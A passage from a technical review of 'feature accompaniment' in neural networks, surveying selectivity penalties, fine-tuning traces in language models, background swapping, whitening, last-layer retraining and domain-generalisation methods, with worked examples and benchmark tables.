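If selectivity is the cause, it matters whether networks need it. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity in individual neurons. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Ordinary training therefore produces strong selectivity that networks largely don't need. Tests on shifted images are needed to show whether reducing it also protects against background changes.

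Other work on fine-tuning mostly concerns features that correlate with the label. Li, Zhang and colleagues write in *EDGE* that foundation models such as Qwen3 and Llama-4 often learn spurious correlations during fine-tuning and then do worse under distribution shifts. Feature accompaniment is therefore only one possible cause when a model loses robustness after fine-tuning.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in language models

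Experiments on language models show that fine-tuning can imprint a feature that all the training examples share. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

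They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their internal activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words). The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added it to the activations as the model wrote, the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data, even when responding to unrelated requests.

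To measure how much the difference revealed, the researchers gave it to an AI agent that had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the difference identified it in only 39%, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its training loss by representing the shared subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the activation along the difference direction with its value in the original model, and did this for three models. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three. Loss on unrelated text fell in two, so the shared feature had been raising their loss on that text. In the third, it rose slightly, about as much as it did when they replaced activations along comparison directions.

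More varied data reduced the effect. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers the agent mostly failed. Adding unrelated texts also made the models, especially a Llama model, learn the intended facts less well. The broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

The traces resemble the red border in that a feature present in every training example becomes part of the network, affects its behaviour elsewhere, and weakens when the data become more varied. But this is only an analogy, because Minder and colleagues do not test whether selective neurons cause the traces. They attribute the traces to overfitting and relate them to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old.

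The task also differs, because a language model learns to predict the next token. If every text is about baking, giving words about baking a higher probability lowers the loss, so the shared subject is useful in training, unlike the red border. In this respect the traces are closer to a linear network learning the average label when one class is more common, which needs no activation asymmetry.

The experiment would be closer to a test of accompaniment if researchers put the same irrelevant sentence in every prompt and computed the loss only on answers that do not depend on it. If changing the sentence then made the fine-tuned model do worse, but not the original model, the sentence's usefulness in training could not explain the drop in performance. Repeating the test with a penalty on neuron selectivity would show whether selectivity contributes to the drop.

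## What could prevent or reduce it?

If a background feature has the same average strength *s* in two equally common classes, the push on its weight is (*p* − *q*) · *s*/2 in the units of the earlier gradient calculation. Lowering the feature's average strength in the training data shrinks this push, and so does making the neurons less selective. A training method can also block part of each weight update, and a correction after training can change how a classifier uses the network's outputs.

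Researchers developed most of these methods to deal with spurious correlation, and none of the experiments below isolates a background that is independent of the label. We therefore have to judge how well each method would work against accompaniment from the mechanism.

### Changing the backgrounds in the training data

Reversing a background feature in a share *f* of the training images would reduce its average strength from *s* to (1 − 2*f*) · *s*. Reversing it in a quarter of the images would halve the push, and reversing it in half of them would remove it. For the red border, this means painting some borders the opposite colour. Random colours would also work if they averaged zero on the network's input scale. The network would also train on unusual borders, so its training loss would rise if its predictions depended on red.

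Balancing the classes across backgrounds removes only the part of the push that comes from correlation, which is already zero when the background is independent of the label. Suppose 90% of a hospital's tissue slides have a purple stain and 10% a pink one, with equal numbers of healthy and tumour slides for each stain. Balancing the classes would change nothing here. For a fully selective neuron, giving the two stains equal weight would reduce the push on purple from 0.45 to 0.25, but raise the push on pink from 0.05 to 0.25. If every slide were purple, reweighting the stains could not reduce the push on purple at all.

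Swapping backgrounds between images is a more thorough way to break a correlation. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, using a few hundred images with hand-labelled patches.
2. Cut out the objects and fill the holes they leave in the backgrounds with an image generator.
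3. Paste each object onto a randomly chosen background and train the classifier on the results.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. In a harder version, they removed these 240 images, so the background predicted the label perfectly. A second collection, Spurious Vehicles, also contains no training images that break the correlation.

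The table compares background swapping with standard training and three other methods. Last-layer retraining fits a new output layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group, where a group is a combination of class and background. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. CORAL makes the representations of different groups statistically similar. The scores are percent accuracy on the worst group.

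| Method | Waterbirds, all groups in training | Waterbirds, without the 240 images | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 9.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| GroupDRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 4.8 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 22.0 | 4.7 |
| Background swapping | above 92.7 | 92.2 | 87.2 |

Only background swapping still worked when every training image followed the correlation. Adding variety to the images did not always help. A mixture of general-purpose image alterations, including colour changes, lowered worst-group accuracy on the harder version of Waterbirds from 33.4% to 15.9%.

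We can learn little about accompaniment from these results, though, because swapping moves backgrounds between images without changing which backgrounds are in the collection. If every picture had a red border, for example, swapping would only replace each border with another red one. Like balancing the cow and camel photographs, swapping removes the correlation part of the push on grass but not the accompaniment part.

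The new backgrounds would reduce accompaniment only if they came from outside the collection and offset what its own backgrounds have in common. They may not need to look realistic. When Roder and Schweighofer filled the holes with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour instead of a generator's output, worst-group accuracy fell by only about two points.

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to all of ImageNet, cutting out each object and pasting it at a random position and varying size onto a background from any class. When training also used basic image alterations, the accuracy of a ViT-B rose from 69.5% to 75.5%, but with the strongest set of alterations it stayed at 81.9%. A ResNet-50 improved by only 0.5 points. On shifted test sets, the gains ranged from about 2 to 19 points across several architectures.

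ImageNet's backgrounds predict the label and also share features across classes, so these gains could come from reducing either effect, or from the changes in position and size. The new backgrounds also came from ImageNet, so the method would have changed the average background features only slightly. Reduced accompaniment is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

### Restricting the weight updates

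Even with an unchanged background, training could keep only the useful part of each update. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting SGD to the core subspace, which consists of all combinations of the core features. Because the features are perpendicular, this means measuring each update Δ*w* along every core feature and discarding the rest:

restricted update = sum over core features of ⟨Δ*w*, *m*ⱼ⟩ · *m*ⱼ

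In the two-example training step, the update was proportional to 0.6 along the core feature and 0.5 along the background feature. The restricted update would keep only the core-feature component, however selective the neuron was, so the background weights would stay close to their small random starting values.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because it requires knowing the core features. They write that finding the right subspace without that knowledge is an open problem.

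In the paper's data model, if we multiply each training input by its label and average the results, the background features cancel between the classes and the core features remain. The average is the sum of the core features, each weighted by its average strength. This gives only one direction in the core subspace, but an input's inner product with it always has the same sign as the input's label, so this direction is enough to classify every example.

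This shortcut fails outside the simple model. In the harder simulation, the two classes' core features came from balls of different sizes. If the balls share a centre, the core features cancel along with the background features, and the average contains nothing useful. If a background feature is correlated with the label, the average includes that feature. Both problems are likely in photographs, where the label is not a simple function of the pixels and backgrounds predict the label.

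In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) used training accuracy to choose a subspace. They were studying a different failure, which involves a layer's null space, the set of directions in which the layer's input can change without changing its output. For example, if a neuron has weights of 1 on the core feature and 0.8 on the background feature, its output stays the same when the core feature falls by 0.8 and the background feature rises by 1. When images from a new domain differ from one another mainly along such directions, the network cannot use the differences.

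Idnani and colleagues found this failure in networks trained on several datasets, including PACS, DomainNet and photographs from wildlife cameras. They projected the networks' intermediate representations onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy, and reported consistent improvements on new domains. In *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023), they also changed how gradient descent updates the weights so that less of the data falls into the null space.

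Zhang and colleagues cite the projection result to support their proposal, but high training accuracy does not identify the core subspace. The method would discard a direction that consists only of background features, since its accuracy is at chance, but a direction that mixes core and background features can still be perfectly accurate. For example, a selective neuron in the network with 30 core and 10 background features separates the classes easily in training, and projecting onto its direction would keep the mixture that causes the harm.

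A method could also reduce the selectivity that drives the background push. Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity penalty does this, and gradient canonicalization may do so during fine-tuning.

### Separating class and domain during fine-tuning

In *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a pre-trained network so that it represents the class and the domain in different directions. They first train two linear classifiers on the network's representations, one for the class and one for the domain, and require the two classifiers' weights to be perpendicular. They then freeze both classifiers and fine-tune the rest of the network.

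Since the classifiers can no longer change, the network can lower its loss only by encoding class information along one set of directions and domain information along the other. This is close to the linearised representation that Zhang and colleagues expect from diverse pre-training, but here training optimises for it directly.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with CLIP and DINOv2 on combinations of class and domain that were missing from the training data, and it did better than common fine-tuning methods. For example, a network trained on sketches of dogs and photographs of guitars might have to recognise a sketch of a guitar. The missing combinations can make the domain predict the class in training, so the improvement may come from less reliance on a spurious correlation.

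The method also needs training data from more than one domain. If a hospital uses the same stain on every slide, all its images have the same domain label and the domain classifier has nothing to learn. The method could treat the stain as a domain only if the training set included slides with other stains, and those slides would already make the background more varied.

### Re-centring representations at test time

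If a changed background moves every representation by the same amount, we can undo the change without labels or further training. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running average of the test images' representations and subtracts it from each one before the final linear classifier. On ImageNet-C, which adds disturbances such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet photographs, this raised the accuracy of a ViT-Base from 55.6% to 59.2% after only 64 test images.

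They measured how much of the displacement is common to all images by comparing the directions of the representations of clean and noisy versions of the same image. A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The average score was −0.44 before re-centring and 0.49 after it. Correcting for a separate shift in each class, which would require labels and clean images, raised it only to 0.64.

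Noise and fog affect all classes alike, so this test is closer to feature accompaniment than tests with spurious correlations. But the noise was not in the training data, so the network had not learned it alongside its core features. The method also improved accuracy on renditions and sketches.

Re-centring completely removes the background from a linearised representation. In the earlier example, the positive and negative examples moved to (0.6, −0.5) and (−0.6, −0.5) when the background reversed. Subtracting their average, (0, −0.5), gives (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0).

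In the theory's two-layer network, however, re-centring should not change the predictions. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so subtracting the average representation subtracts the average output. That average stays at zero after a background change, because the change weakens the neurons equally for both classes. In the network with 10 background features, re-centring therefore leaves the weakened outputs at 5 and −5.

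Re-centring can correct a shift that favours some classes over others, but it cannot restore lost margin. Real networks are less symmetrical, so a background change may weaken the neurons for some classes more than for others. Re-centring could then correct the part of the error due to that imbalance.

### Whitening before fitting a classifier

Whitening also corrects the representation, but before the classifier is fitted. It centres the training representations, removes the correlations between their coordinates, and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this removes a linear probe's preference for high-variance features.

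The preference arises because training favours small weights. If one feature varies five times as much as another, a weight one fifth as large has the same effect on the output, and its square is only 1/25 as large. A classifier therefore needs smaller weights to use the feature with the larger variance, even if that feature predicts the label less reliably.

In their synthetic data, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was five times as large as the core feature. This correlation did not hold in the test data. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on every group when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and still did much better than standard training when there were more. For the case with more noise features than examples, they derive the weights to which the whitened classifier converges. With the values in their simulation, the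 core feature contributes about 0.97 to the output on average and the spurious feature about 0.02.

Whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks for spurious correlation. It helps less against feature accompaniment, because a linear probe trained on balanced classes already puts almost no weight on a background that is independent of the label. The damage occurs in the hidden layers, and rescaling their outputs cannot recover evidence from core features that a ReLU has blocked.

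Whitening could make a nearly constant background feature more harmful. Suppose a background feature averages 0.9 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Whitening stretches it a hundredfold, so a reversal to −0.9 becomes a shift of 180 units. With 10,000 examples, the feature's chance correlation with the label would typically be about 0.01. If the probe's weight is about that large, the reversal changes its output by 1.8, enough to change many predictions. Holstege and colleagues adjust their variance estimates to avoid inflating uninformative directions, which should reduce this risk when training examples are scarce.

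### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting, the version of last-layer retraining in the table above. It fits a new output layer on held-out data. This is based on the idea that the hidden layers have already learned the core features, and the problem is that the old output layer relies too much on the spurious ones.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works even when the held-out data are not perfectly balanced. Retraining gave large improvements when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data, but none when the balance was the same. These results did not support their initial suspicion that fitting the layer on new examples was itself helpful.

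This main source of improvement is missing in accompaniment because the classes are already balanced across backgrounds. Retraining could still help if the held-out data included new backgrounds that did not silence the neurons.

Retraining the output layer also leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so the next classifier trained on them can rely on the background again. *BiasFlow* (2026) tests this by freezing a network's hidden layers and fitting a new output layer on biased data. With hidden layers trained by GroupDRO, worst-group accuracy was 40.7%. Adding a penalty on the hidden layers raised it to 64.1%. Good worst-group accuracy with one output layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the hidden layers ignore the background.

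Fitting the classifier to an earlier layer might also help, as Uselis and Oh (2025) propose in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*. If a later ReLU blocks the core evidence when the background changes, an earlier layer may still contain it. They study distribution shifts in general and do not test this explanation.

### Objectives for domain generalisation

Domain generalisation methods change the training objective. They use data from several domains, such as photographs and paintings, to try to produce a network that also works in a new one. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 15 algorithms as baselines for their DomainNet experiment, including standard training, GroupDRO, CORAL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The distilled student network had higher effective robustness than networks trained only on the in-distribution data.

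Zhang and colleagues argue that many such algorithms fail because researchers derived them from linear models, or from models that ignore how training works. One example is IRM, which looks for a representation on which the same output layer is the best choice in every training domain. A spurious correlation usually varies in strength between domains, so a network that depends on it will have a different best output layer in each, and IRM penalises this.

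A background that is independent of the label need not cause any such difference. In the network with 30 core and 10 background features, for example, if the average background strength is 0.4 in one training domain and 0.6 in another, the average margins are 9.5 and 10.5. The hinge loss is zero in both domains, so no change to the output layer would lower it and IRM has nothing to penalise. GroupDRO has no high-loss domain to focus on. The network still loses half its margin when the background reverses.

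Methods that compare representations instead of losses could detect that the background makes the neurons slightly more active in the second domain. CORAL would penalise this extra activity if it also changed how the neurons' outputs vary together, and domain-adversarial training (DANN) would penalise it if an auxiliary classifier could use it to identify the domain. But both methods need training domains that differ in the background feature, so neither would penalise a red border that appeared in every domain.

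Benchmarks of image classifiers show little benefit from any of these objectives. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compiles results from earlier papers on PACS, where each domain in turn serves as the unseen one:

| Method | Average accuracy on unseen domains (%) | Accuracy on unseen sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.3 |
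| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| DANN | 83.7 | 73.5 |
| IRM | 83.5 | 76.1 |

CORAL beats standard training by 0.7 points on average, but none of the four methods beats it on sketches. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports the same pattern for DomainBed, a larger benchmark, where no algorithm in the original comparison beat standard training by more than 1%. ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of standard training, later beat the newer methods too.

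The same paper proves that standard training on pooled data can be improved when the relation between inputs and labels differs between domains. A network should then use information about the domain in its predictions. This improvement does not apply in the theory of accompaniment, because the core features there determine the label in the same way in every domain.

Results are better for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare standard training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and none is consistently best. MBCD, for example, had the highest average accuracy in recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but the lowest in diagnosing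 motor faults.

Their detailed results are somewhat more favourable than this conclusion. Three of the eight methods had a higher average accuracy than standard training in all ten comparisons with several training domains. The gains of one of them, MOOSA, ranged from 1.0 points in judging sentiment to 8.3 points in diagnosing motor faults. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, rather than using a penalty derived from a linear model. But a new kitchen or a motor running under different conditions changes many features at once, so these gains could just as easily come from weaker spurious correlations or better use of the combined inputs as from less accompaniment.
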